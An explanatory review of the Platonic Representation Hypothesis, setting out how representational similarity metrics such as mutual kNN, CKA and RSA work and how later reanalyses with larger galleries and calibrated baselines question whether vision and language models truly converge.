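# Do neural network representations really converge? Reanalyses with other metrics, baselines and datasets

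## How the similarity of two models' representations is measured

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that the representations inside neural networks are converging toward one shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks are trained on different data, with different objectives or on different kinds of input. They expect the convergence to go further as models grow and learn from more data and more tasks. They named its end point after Plato, who held that the things people perceive are shadows of an ideal reality.

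The hypothesis concerns where training leads in the long run, so measurements on existing models can strengthen or weaken the support for it but can't settle it. The best-known support is a set of scores that compare language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A reanalysis compares the same or similar models using another similarity measure, more images, or a different baseline for chance agreement. The result can change what the scores are evidence for. They might reflect a shared and detailed picture of the world, rough agreement about categories, or in part the measuring procedure itself. This also matters in practice because, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave*, proponents of training on text alone have taken the hypothesis as validation. If every kind of data leads to the same representation, one may as well use the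 most convenient kind.

### Vectors, layers and paired inputs

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. The vector's length, called the layer's width or embedding dimension, is typically several hundred to several thousand. Each vector is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and inputs that the model treats as similar lie close together.

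A vision encoder is a network that turns images into such vectors, and a language model does the same for text. Both produce many vectors per input, one for each image patch or word fragment, so the analyst has to reduce them to one. Huh and colleagues used the vision model's class token, a special vector that serves as a summary of the whole image, and averaged the language model's vectors over the caption.

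Comparing two models' vectors number by number would be meaningless, because their widths usually differ and nothing links the fifth number in one model to the fifth number in the other. Neuroscientists had the same problem when comparing brain regions with each other or with computer models, and they get around it by comparing relations among items. The method is to measure how similar each item is to every other item within each model, then compare the two resulting tables of similarities. The neuroscience article *Representational geometry* calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick", because it removes the need to match individual neurons to individual units of a network.

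This method also works when the two models cannot take the same input, as long as the inputs come in pairs. For example, a photograph of a ferry goes into the vision encoder and its caption goes into the language model, and the pair counts as one item. If the ferry photograph is near a photograph of a lighthouse in the vision encoder's representation space, one can check whether the two captions are also near each other in the language model's. The set of items searched for neighbours is called the gallery, and *n* is its size.

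### Mutual nearest neighbours

Most of the dispute involves the mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour score, or mutual kNN. It compares one layer of each model and is calculated as follows.

1. Scale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts. (Huh and colleagues also cut off unusually large entries, which transformer networks tend to produce.)
2. For each item, list the *k* other items nearest to it in the first model. Make a separate list for the same item in the second model.
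3. Count the items that appear on both lists and divide by *k*.
4. Average the result over all *n* items.

As a formula, with N_A(i) and N_B(i) for the two lists of item i:

mutual kNN = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that every item has the same *k* neighbours in both models, and 0 means that no item has any neighbours in common between them. Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024. They computed the score for every pair of layers and kept the highest, the layer maximum, because nobody knows in advance which layers of the two models correspond.

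An invented example with six items and *k* = 2 makes the steps concrete. Suppose that both models have a width of one, so that each item is a single position on a line. (The example skips the scaling step, which would turn every position into 1 or −1.)

| Item | Position, image model | Position, language model | Two nearest, image model | Two nearest, language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
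| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| horse | 4 | 8 | cat, dog | carriage, bus | 0 |
| carriage | 10 | 11 | horse, car | horse, bus | 1 |
| car | 12 | 17 | carriage, bus | carriage, bus | 2 |
| bus | 17 | 13 | carriage, car | carriage, car | 2 |

The two models' neighbor lists share 9 of 12 entries, so mutual kNN is 9/12, or 0.75. Most of the mismatch comes from the horse, which is among the animals in the image model and among the vehicles in the language model.

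Whether 0.75 is high depends on what unrelated models would score. Fix an item and its *k* neighbours in the first model. If the second model has nothing to do with the first, its list is a random draw of *k* from the other *n* − 1 items, and each of the first model's neighbours has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being in it. The expected overlap is therefore k²/(n − 1) items, and dividing by *k* gives a chance score of

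k/(n − 1).

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the formal proof. In the example chance is 2/5, or 0.4: two random pairs drawn from five items coincide completely one time in ten, share one item six times in ten and share nothing the remaining three times. For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024 chance is 10/1,023, about 0.0098. (Koepke and colleagues divide by *n* instead of *n* − 1, which at this size makes no visible difference.)

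The chance score depends only on *k* and *n*, so wide models do not score higher by chance than narrow ones. A mutual kNN score is hard to interpret without knowing *k* and *n*. With *k* fixed at 10, the chance score for a gallery of a million items is about 0.00001. If *k* instead grows in proportion to the gallery, say as *n*/100, the chance score stays near 0.01 at every size. When *k* reaches *n* − 1, each item's neighbor list contains every other item, so any two models score 1.

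### Measures that use every pair of items

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the main alternative. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Write the first model's vectors as the rows of a table X and the second model's as the rows of a table Y, and subtract from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

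CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula hides a simple idea. Within one model, take the inner product of every two items, that is, multiply their centred vectors entry by entry and add up. The inner product is positive when both items depart from the average in the same direction and negative when they depart in opposite directions. This gives an *n* × *n* table for each model. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when one reads each as a single long list of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 only when the tables are proportional.

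With a width of one, the formula reduces to the squared correlation between the two columns of positions. In the example, the correlation is 0.886, so CKA is 0.78.

CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated or uniformly scaled, but changes when it is stretched in only some directions. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives all full-rank representations the same score once their width reaches the number of items. Many language models are wider than 1,024, so this problem applies to a gallery of 1,024 items.

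Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. Its basic object is a square table with one row and one column per item, in which each entry records how dissimilar two items are. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes such a table for brain recordings, with zeros on the diagonal, where each stimulus meets itself. RSA takes the n(n − 1)/2 distances on one side of the diagonal for each model and correlates the two lists:

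RSA(X, Y) = correlation(distances in X, distances in Y).

Gröger and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank from shortest to longest. The six items have 15 distances between them. The squared differences in rank between the two models add up to 176, so the correlation is 1 − 6 · 176/(15 · 224), or 0.69.

Three other measures turn up often enough to need a line each:

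- CKNNA, which Huh and colleagues devised, applies the CKA formula but counts only pairs of items that are near neighbours in both models.
- SVCCA keeps the directions along which each representation varies most and averages the correlations between the best-matching linear combinations of them.
- Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection of one set of vectors onto the other.

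All of these measures reduce the comparison to one number. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that such a number gives the degree of similarity between two models but does not identify the features they share.

### What happens when distances stretch

Mutual kNN depends only on which items are nearest, not on how near they are. Applying an increasing function to all the distances in a model therefore leaves every list of neighbours unchanged, but it can change the CKA score.

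The image model in the example shows how large the effect can be. Build a second representation of the six items in which each distance *d* becomes

√(2 · (1 − e^(−d²/2))).

The function rises steeply at first and then flattens. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 become about 0.89, 1.32 and 1.41, and all longer ones end up just below 1.4142. Six points can have exactly these distances, but they need five dimensions instead of one. The order of the distances has not changed, so mutual kNN between the old and the new representation is 1 for every *k*. CKA is 0.56, because the old items vary along a single direction while the new ones are nearly all equally far from one another, which spreads them over five directions and makes the two tables of inner products dissimilar.

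A sharper curve lowers the score further. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for unit-length vectors, CKA approaches √(PR/(n − 1)) as the curve gets sharper. Here n is the number of items, and PR, the participation ratio, is the effective number of directions along which they vary. The same formula holds for the six points on a line, where PR is 1 and the limit is √(1/5), or about 0.45. For 1,024 items that varied along one direction, the limit would be about 0.03, even though every item would keep the same neighbours.

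Training might stretch a representation in this way. Shi and colleagues studied a simplified model of contrastive learning, a method that teaches a network to place matching inputs close together. They proved that two contrastive objectives can lead to representations whose distances differ by this kind of curve but keep the same order. It is less certain how far the proof applies to real networks, because several of their predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

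Whether stretching a representation changes its RSA score depends on the type of correlation used, which is easy to overlook. With Spearman's correlation, the stretched representation still scores 1, because the stretching did not change the ranks of the distances. With Pearson correlation, which uses the distances themselves, it scores 0.48.

### Local and global measures

Researchers call mutual kNN a local measure and CKA and RSA global ones. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 items, mutual kNN uses only each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model, fewer than 1% of the other items. It doesn't use the order of those neighbours or their distances from the item. It also counts them even if they aren't close to the item. In a gallery with only one ferry, for example, the ferry's nearest neighbour may be a castle because the gallery contains nothing closer.

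CKA and RSA use all 523,776 pairs. CKA gives more weight to a pair the further both of its items lie from the average, so broad differences between groups of items can obscure the arrangement within a group. Huh and colleagues preferred mutual kNN partly for this reason. They had found only a very weak trend with CKA, and they argued that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical.

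A second invented example shows that a global measure can miss local differences. In one model, three animals are at positions 0, 1 and 3, and three vehicles are at 100, 101 and 103. In the other, the second and third animals have swapped places, and so have the second and third vehicles. CKA between the two models is 0.999, but every item has a different nearest neighbour in each model, so mutual kNN at *k* = 1 is 0, below the chance score of 0.2. At *k* = 2 it is 1, because each item's two nearest neighbours are the other two members of its group. The choice of *k* therefore determines how fine a difference the score can detect, and a small change in *k* can move the score from 0 to 1.

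This also limits what a score on one measure implies about another. If CKA is exactly 1, all distances agree up to a common factor, so all neighbours agree too. Shi and colleagues use such implications to rank measures by strength, with CKA above neighbour overlap. But they warn that the ranking does not automatically hold for imperfect scores, which are the only kind that real models produce. Chance also affects the scores, since the CKA of two unrelated representations rises with their width.

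*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the words "local" and "global" also cover two differences at once. The first is scale, meaning whether a measure considers only close neighbours or the whole gallery. The second is whether it compares which items are related or how far apart they are. Mutual kNN is local and concerns only which items are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on the sizes of the similarities. RSA with Spearman's correlation covers the whole gallery but uses only the order of the distances. If two models agree by mutual kNN and disagree by CKA, either difference could be the reason.

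## The case that representations are converging

Researchers had found similar representations in differently trained networks well before Huh and colleagues' 2024 position paper, which reviews many of their results. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), for example, joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another with a simple learned connector. One network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object, and the other on photographs of places, yet the joined network still performed well. In 2022 Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear map, and the combination could caption images and answer questions about them. Huh and colleagues argued that such findings belong to a trend, and they added experiments and a theory of where the trend leads.

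Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains why some kinds of agreement between models are better evidence of convergence than others. Two models trained on the same dataset may agree because both picked up its quirks. That explanation is less plausible when the datasets differ, and least plausible when one model has seen only images and the other only text. Agreement between vision models and language models is therefore the strongest evidence.

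### Agreement among vision models

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. To rate each model's competence, they trained linear classifiers on its representations for the 19 tasks of VTAB, a benchmark that covers natural photographs and more specialised images. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by competence and computed mutual kNN within each group, using *k* = 10 and 1,000 photographs of places.

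Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. The authors wrote that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". Most of the measures they tried gave similar rankings, so the choice of measure made little difference here.

Sixty of the 78 models are ResNets, an older type of vision network, trained contrastively on many different image sets, some of them synthetic. The strong models may agree more than the weak ones partly because they were trained on similar photographs, while the weak models were trained on very different images.

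### Agreement between vision and language models

For the cross-modal experiment, Huh and colleagues used language models of several sizes from three families: BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models came from five families, all of them vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches:

- models that had learned to classify the images in ImageNet-21K, a large version of ImageNet
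- MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches
- DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions
- CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions
- CLIP with further training on ImageNet classification.

The score for each pair of models was the highest mutual kNN value across layers, computed on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs with *k* = 10. Gröger and colleagues later repeated the protocol with the same model families, using 204 pairs of models.

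The measure of language performance was 1 minus bits-per-byte on four million tokens (words or word fragments) of web text. Bits-per-byte is the average number of bits a model uses to encode one byte of text, and a model that predicts the text better uses fewer.

Alignment rose roughly linearly with language performance, and it also rose with the quality of the vision model. CLIP models scored higher than the others, which is unsurprising because they had learned from captions. Extra training on classification lowered their scores. The results for DINOv2 and MAE are more informative because neither was trained on language.

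Huh and colleagues also tested whether alignment with DINOv2 predicts how well a language model performs, adding newer families such as LLaMA 3, Gemma and Mistral. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose linearly with alignment, while accuracy on the mathematics problems of GSM8K looked more like a sudden rise. Larger language models tend to improve at everything together, so neither result shows that a more vision-like representation makes a model reason better. Models from one family also share much of their training, so the plots contain fewer independent observations than points.

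### Why models might converge, and on what

According to the theory, three pressures in training push representations to converge. A model that must solve many tasks has fewer workable representations available than one that must solve only a few. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and more strongly as they grow, which should keep large models from fitting the same data in needlessly different ways.

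To say what the models would converge on, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world and derive the result in four steps.

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events. Each kind of data, such as images or text, records every event in a one-to-one way, so that no information is lost.
2. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations that occurred close together in time and pairs drawn at random. It learns vectors whose inner product tells the two kinds of pair apart.
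3. For the best possible learner, the inner product of two observations *a* and *b* equals their pointwise mutual information, PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))], plus a constant. P(a, b) is the probability of drawing the two as a nearby pair.
4. Because the recording is one-to-one, an event's image and its sentence occur equally often and in the same company. The PMI table is therefore the same for images and for text.

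If a ferry and a lighthouse each appear with a probability of 1% and appear together with a probability of 0.1%, they co-occur ten times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. If they appeared independently, their PMI would be 0.

The constant cancels in distances computed from inner products. The theory therefore predicts that every distance will be the same in a vision model and a language model, which is a much closer match than sharing a list of neighbours. Identical distances would give a CKA score of 1.

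The proof covers contrastive learners, but the language models in the experiment learn by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues cite related results for predictive learners, and they present the PMI table as only one candidate for the endpoint. They also tried the idea on colours, computing one layout from how often pixel colours occur near each other in small photographs and others from language models' vectors for 20 colour words. All the layouts roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. Colour is a favourable case, though, because people name colours by looking at them.

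### What the authors conceded

The highest vision-language score was about 0.16. At *k* = 10, this means an image and its caption share on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues asked whether the gap between this score and 1 reflects noise or major differences, and left the question open. Newer models have not closed the gap. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports a peak of 0.143 between vision and language models, compared with 0.538 between vision models.

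The choice of measure also mattered more across modalities than among vision models. An appendix reports the trend using CKNNA, which equals CKA when *k* covers the whole gallery and resembles mutual kNN when *k* is small. The trend was clear for small *k* but became inconclusive as *k* grew. The plot shows changes from the smallest model in standard deviations, so it indicates how consistent the trend is, not how high the scores are. Gröger and colleagues found that uncorrected CKA rises with language performance (correlation 0.86). This need not contradict the "very weak trend" that Huh and colleagues reported for CKA, because a small rise can still be steady.

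Huh and colleagues' most far-reaching concession is that different kinds of input can carry different information. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" in an image. The one-to-one assumption fails in such cases. They therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which alignment rises only to a cap set by the information the two inputs share and by the capacity of each model. They add that the cap may not matter in practice, since CLIP is trained to keep only what images and captions have in common and still does well on many purely visual tasks.

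They ran a preliminary test on images with very long captions. A language model condensed each caption to several lengths, and the average alignment across models rose with caption length. Short captions therefore lower the score, but the test does not show how far better captions could raise it. Koepke and colleagues later found that the gain levels off well before vision and language models agree as closely as two vision models do. The cap also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any low score to missing information unless someone measures how much information the pairs share.

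### The argument in four premises

Huh and colleagues do not number their steps, but the inference from the scores to the hypothesis needs four premises:

1. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models rises with capability.
2. The rise is not an artifact of the measuring procedure.
3. The rise will continue.
4. Its endpoint is one shared representation.

Hardly anyone disputes that overlap rises for the original models on the original 1,024 pairs. Koepke and colleagues reproduced the rise, but it disappeared when they enlarged the gallery to a million items and kept *k* at 10. It returned when they increased *k* in proportion to the gallery. They take this to mean that the original trend is real but holds only for coarse neighbourhoods.

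Gröger and colleagues raised the suspicion of an artifact by showing that wide and deep models can get higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by calibration, which rescales each score so that 0 is a level that randomly re-paired items rarely exceed and 1 is perfect agreement. Calibration removed most of the trend in CKA and other global measures but barely changed the trend in mutual kNN. The main evidence from 2024 used mutual kNN, so it survives the correction, but the claim of a single shared representation loses most of its support from global measures. Gröger and colleagues say that their own view, that representations converge only in their local neighbourhoods, refines the original hypothesis and does not refute it.

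Whether the rise will continue is an open empirical question. Koepke and colleagues report that recent language models no longer follow the trend on reasoning benchmarks.

The claim about the endpoint faces the most opposition. Koepke and colleagues think that images and text share broad categories but arrange the details differently. You and colleagues find that representations converge on which items are related, both across the whole gallery and among close neighbours, but much less on how far apart the items are. Shi and colleagues object to the inference itself, because the hypothesis requires the strongest criterion in their ranking, while its evidence, neighbour overlap, is near the bottom. The PMI argument supports their objection, since it predicts equal distances and the experiment tested only for shared neighbours.

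The original authors do not appear to have published a reply to these reanalyses. The closest thing to a reply is an interview that Phillip Isola, the senior author, gave to Quanta Magazine before the reanalyses came out. Isola acknowledged that the issue was far from settled, but found cases of convergence more compelling than cases where it may be absent, because commonalities explain more than differences do. That is a reason to study what models share, but not evidence of how much they share. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave* and a former adviser to three of the four original authors, objected in the same article that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design. The disagreement seems friendly, since Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing it with them.

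### Does agreement show that models represent reality?

Even if all four premises held, the shared representation might not be a representation of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that some internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The correlation alone does not determine whether the state stands for dogs, for dogs or badly lit horses, or for a pattern of light that both produce. According to teleosemantics, one influential answer, what a state represents depends on its function, and therefore on how the rest of the system uses it. Similarity scores contain no information about use, so even perfect agreement between two models would not settle what their states represent.

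Landau and Keren treat the corrections by Gröger and colleagues as a practical instance of this problem, but the connection is looser than they suggest. Calibration tests whether two models agree more than expected by chance, and even a perfectly calibrated score would not show what either model represents. Landau and Keren object only to the strong reading, on which models recover the structure of reality. They allow a modest reading, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data.

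In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that representations from different kinds of data have a common structure, but reject the claim that this structure represents reality at its most fundamental. They take no stand on three intermediate claims: that the common structure is growing, that it is accurate, and that it is becoming more accurate. One of their counterexamples is the dragon. The word is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese counterpart has the same neighbours, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, although dragons do not exist. Ramidi and Scharp think the common structure arises because things that people experience together also appear together in their writing and pictures.

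Huh and colleagues partly answer this objection by allowing an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. This definition covers dragons, because stories and pictures of them occur together. But "reality" then means little more than the statistics of the data.

*Reality and Practice* deliberately takes roughly that position. It accepts the convergence and the mathematics but drops the Platonic interpretation, arguing that the mathematics deals only with relations among items and that its endpoint is a co-occurrence statistic of the data. Drawing on the later Wittgenstein, it proposes instead that human practice under physical constraints links vision and language, and that the common geometry is a snapshot of this changing practice.

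This relational reading explains the same scores with fewer assumptions. In the PMI argument, the statistics of the data equal those of the world only because of the one-to-one assumption, which Huh and colleagues concede does not strictly hold for real images and text. The Wikipedia pairs are not evidence for one reading over the other, because people chose the pictures and wrote the captions.

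## The case that only coarse categories are shared

Huh and colleagues used a gallery of 1,024 items, so an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of it. Two models can agree on some of those ten just by agreeing on what kind of thing a picture shows. In an April 2026 preprint, Koepke and colleagues say they think the original scores show little more than that. When they enlarged the gallery to millions of items, agreement between vision and language models about individual neighbours nearly disappeared. In their view, the models still match on broad categories, as one would expect if they learned from overlapping internet data.

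### Why a larger gallery is a finer test

Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with cars. If a gallery contains only two cars, the vision model and the language model will probably both pick the second as the nearest neighbour of the first, because nothing else in the gallery is closer. Mutual kNN counts this as agreement. In a gallery with thousands of cars, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same model of car in a different pose. Both neighbours are closer matches than before, but they are no longer the same item.

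Nearest neighbours get closer as the gallery grows. In the original gallery of 1,024 items, an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 have an average cosine similarity of 0.799, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Among a million Wikipedia pairs, the average is 0.906. For captions in OpenLLaMA, it rises from 0.502 to 0.757. Even at *k* = 10, the neighbours in the large gallery are closer (0.888 for images, 0.701 for captions) than the single nearest one in the small gallery. Agreement at *k* = 10 among a million items is therefore a stricter test than agreement at *k* = 1 among 1,024.

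How fine the test is depends mainly on *k*/*n*, the fraction of the gallery counted as neighbours. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but 0.001% of a million. To keep the fraction at 1%, *k* must be 10,000 for a gallery of a million and 150,000 for a gallery of 15 million.

### From 1,024 items to 15 million

The main experiment compares DINOv2 with a three-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA. The original 1,024 pairs remain the queries, and only the gallery (the set searched for neighbours) grows, so a change in the score can't come from averaging over different items. Koepke and colleagues used up to a million pairs from the same Wikipedia collection and up to 15 million from LAION-400M, a collection of web images with English captions. They chose the best pair of layers on the original gallery and kept that pair for the larger ones.

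The scores below are theirs. The other columns follow from the scores by arithmetic.

| *k* | Gallery | Mutual kNN | Chance score | Score divided by chance | Shared neighbours over all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 | about 1,380 of 10,240 |
| 10 | 15 million | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | 12,000 | about 80 of 10,240 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 | 59 of 1,024 |
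| 1 | 15 million | 0.001 | 0.000000067 | 15,000 | 1 of 1,024 |

With *k* = *n*/100, by contrast, the score stays roughly level at every gallery size.

The largest gallery also adds LAION items from the wider web, whereas the queries come from Wikipedia, so some of the drop could reflect this mismatch. The mismatch can't explain the whole drop, because the scores also fall in the million-item gallery, which is all Wikipedia.

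Koepke and colleagues also devised a measure that fixes the radius of the neighbourhood instead of the number of neighbours.

1. For each query and each model, find the similarity between the query and its *k*-th nearest fellow query. This sets the radius.
2. As the gallery grows, count every item within that radius as a neighbour.
3. The two models now have neighbour sets of different sizes, so divide the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one of them.

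If each model has ten neighbours and they share two, there are 18 distinct neighbours and this variable-*k* score is 2/18, or 0.11. In the smallest gallery the score is a rescaled version of mutual kNN, and the two measures diverge only when items are added. On ImageNet photographs, the variable-*k* score stayed level as the gallery grew, while the score at fixed *k* fell. Adding items therefore did not change the proportion of neighbours that the two models shared within a given radius.

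### Duplicates, layers and captions

Large web collections contain many copies of the same picture. If a query has a near-copy in the gallery, both models will find it, and the overlap will rise regardless of how the models organise different images. Koepke and colleagues therefore reduced each image to a 64-bit fingerprint of its broad light-and-dark pattern and treated two images as duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most two bits. They also removed repeated captions, such as "Coat of arms", which appeared 2,716 times in the Wikipedia pool, and "Patent Drawing", which appeared 10,027 times in the LAION pool. This cleaning removed a third of the 3.6 million Wikipedia pairs and about 14% of the 20 million LAION pairs. The galleries are random samples of the remaining pairs.

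The paper reports that the matches in the galleries of 1 million and 15 million items are mostly near-duplicates that were not removed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels to one side. The score of 0.001 at *k* = 1 corresponds to one match among 1,024 queries. That match may well be a near-duplicate, so real agreement on the nearest neighbour could be zero at this scale.

Three other explanations for the drop fared badly:

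- **Layers.** The best layers for a small gallery might be the wrong ones for a large gallery. Koepke and colleagues repeated the search at six sizes up to a million, and the scores still fell.
- **Captions.** Wikipedia captions are often short. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write new ones from the images themselves, averaging 478 words. These raised the scores overall but did not stop the decline.
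- **Models.** Larger versions of both models gave the same pattern, as did the language models Gemma and Mistral and the vision models Pixio and CLIP, even though CLIP learned from captions.

### Pairs that receive the same input

Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same modality, to test whether any two models would diverge in a gallery this dense. At *k* = 1, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62 across all gallery sizes, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Same-modality scores fell by a factor of two at most, while the vision-language score at *k* = 1 fell by a factor of about 50.

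These ranges come from models of one family, which are unusually similar. Pairing DINOv2 with CLIP's vision encoder is a fairer comparison because the two don't share a training recipe. That pair scores lower, but its score, like theirs, varies far less than those of the vision-language pairs.

The control doesn't equalise the inputs. Two vision models receive the same photograph, and two language models receive the same caption, but a vision model and a language model receive different information about the same item. The comparison rules out gallery size as a sufficient cause of the collapse, but it can't show whether the collapse occurs because the models organise information differently or because they received different information. The long captions address part of this problem.

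### Above chance but far from agreement

A defender of convergence might point to the fifth column of the table. Relative to chance, agreement does not collapse at all. It rises from 14 times chance to about 12,000 times at *k* = 10, because the chance score shrinks much faster than the measured one. (Koepke and colleagues give a figure of about 800 for the 15-million gallery, but a score of 0.008 would be 800 times chance in a gallery of one million.)

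Koepke and colleagues reply that a score far above chance shows that two arrangements are related, but not that they have converged. If the models had the same representation, their neighbour lists would coincide, but in the largest gallery more than 99% of the entries differ.

This reply is sound, but the enrichment does indicate how coarse the shared structure is. Suppose that two models sort a gallery into the same *M* categories and choose neighbours at random within each category. For a category of *C* items, larger than *k*, the expected overlap is about *k*/*C*, which is *n*/*C* times chance. Averaged over all items, this comes to *M* times chance, whatever the sizes of the categories. The original score of 0.135 is therefore what two models would get if they agreed only on a division of the Wikipedia pictures into about 14 categories, which fits the claim of coarse overlap well.

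The same calculation makes the claim harder to sustain in the larger galleries. The models would need to agree on 59 categories at *k* = 1 in the original gallery, and on about 12,000 at *k* = 10 among 15 million items. For comparison, ImageNet's standard set of photographs has 1,000 classes. The 12,000 figure is surely too high, because many of the roughly 80 shared neighbours are leftover duplicates, and much of the rest could come from a few tiny groups, such as pictures of one particular building. But even if nine in ten of those matches were duplicates, the remainder would still correspond to more than a thousand categories. The scores suggest that agreement declines gradually as the neighbourhoods shrink, with no obvious level at which it stops.

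The steady score at *k* = *n*/100 also does not show that the shared structure consists of categories. Koepke and colleagues base that claim on ImageNet, where the two models' neighbours are usually of the right class but rarely the same picture. Even at 1% of the gallery, most neighbours differ between the models, so if the models share coarse structure, they share only part of it.

### The capability trend in a large gallery

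In the gallery of a million items, the rise in alignment with language performance disappeared at *k* = 10 but returned at *k* = 10,000, or 1% of the gallery, where it largely matched the original trend. Koepke and colleagues therefore raise the same objection to the local neighbourhoods in which Gröger and colleagues found convergence. Those neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of the gallery or more, so they were coarse by this standard.

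The loss of better language models' advantage at *k* = 10 is weaker evidence than its return at *k* = 10,000, because the raw scores at *k* = 10 are close to zero. If every score shrank to a tenth, a lead of 0.04 would become 0.004, although the stronger model would be ahead by the same proportion. Small scores also rest on few matches. A score of 0.008, for example, means only about 80 shared neighbours across all 1,024 queries, too few to show modest differences between models reliably. Testing many more queries, and reporting each result as a proportion of the model's original score, would show whether better language models have lost their advantage or whether it has become too small to see.

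### The reply that the scale has changed

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues accepted that the scores fall but attributed the fall at least partly to the shrinking of the neighbourhood. Their argument relies on a theorem they call the crossing law.

Take one item and draw a boundary around its *k* nearest neighbours in model A. Model B arranges the items somewhat differently, so it pushes some of these neighbours out across the boundary and pulls other items in. Both lists have length *k*, so every neighbour that leaves makes room for a newcomer, and the overlap drops by one. To predict the loss, choose the boundary in model B at which the expected numbers of departures and arrivals are equal, and call that number κ. The expected share of lost neighbours is then

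κ/k, with an error of at most √(κ/2)/k.

For *k* = 10 and five expected crossings, the predicted loss is 50%, plus or minus 16 percentage points. The theorem assumes that the items are drawn independently, but it doesn't require the models to differ in any particular way.

An invented example shows why the gallery size matters. Two maps record the houses along a straight road. One is exact, and the other misplaces houses by 10 metres on average. For a house that both maps place correctly, we can look up the ten nearest neighbours on each map.

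- If there is one house per 100 metres on average, the ten neighbours lie within about 500 metres. Only houses near the edge of that range can cross it, and the lists differ by about 1%.
- If there is one house per metre, the ten neighbours lie within about 5 metres. An error of 10 metres is now larger than the whole neighbourhood, and with normally distributed errors the lists differ by about 70%.

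The maps are equally accurate in both cases. Only the number of houses differs, which changes the radius over which the neighbour lists compare the maps. If *k* grew in proportion to the number of houses, the radius would stay at 500 metres and the overlap at 99%. Koepke and colleagues found this pattern with *k* = *n*/100.

But a denser gallery does not always lower the overlap. If the second map's errors were always 2% of the distance, they would shrink along with the neighbourhood, and the overlap would stay the same at every density. If the errors shrank faster than the distance, the overlap would rise towards 1. Shi and colleagues conjecture that pairs of models fall into three corresponding classes, in which overlap at fixed *k* tends towards 1, some value between 0 and 1, or 0. They consider the vision-language collapse consistent with the last class, in which one model separates items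 that the other places arbitrarily close together.

### The test on COCO photographs

Shi and colleagues measured the effect on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with galleries of 256 to 16,384 images. They took representations from the middle layers of each model and averaged over five random orderings of the images. At *k* = 10, the median score across 15 vision-language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

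They summarised each pair by the slope of its log score against log gallery size. A slope of −1 means that doubling the gallery halves the score, and a slope of 0 means that the score does not change with gallery size. The last two columns below follow from the slopes.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Median slope | Change when the gallery doubles | Share of the score left after 64-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
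| Vision and language | 15 | −0.57 | −33% | 9% |
| Vision and vision | 10 | −0.21 | −14% | 42% |
| Language models of identical design, different random seeds | 4 | −0.01 | −1% | 96% |
| Chance | | −1.00 | −50% | 1.6% |

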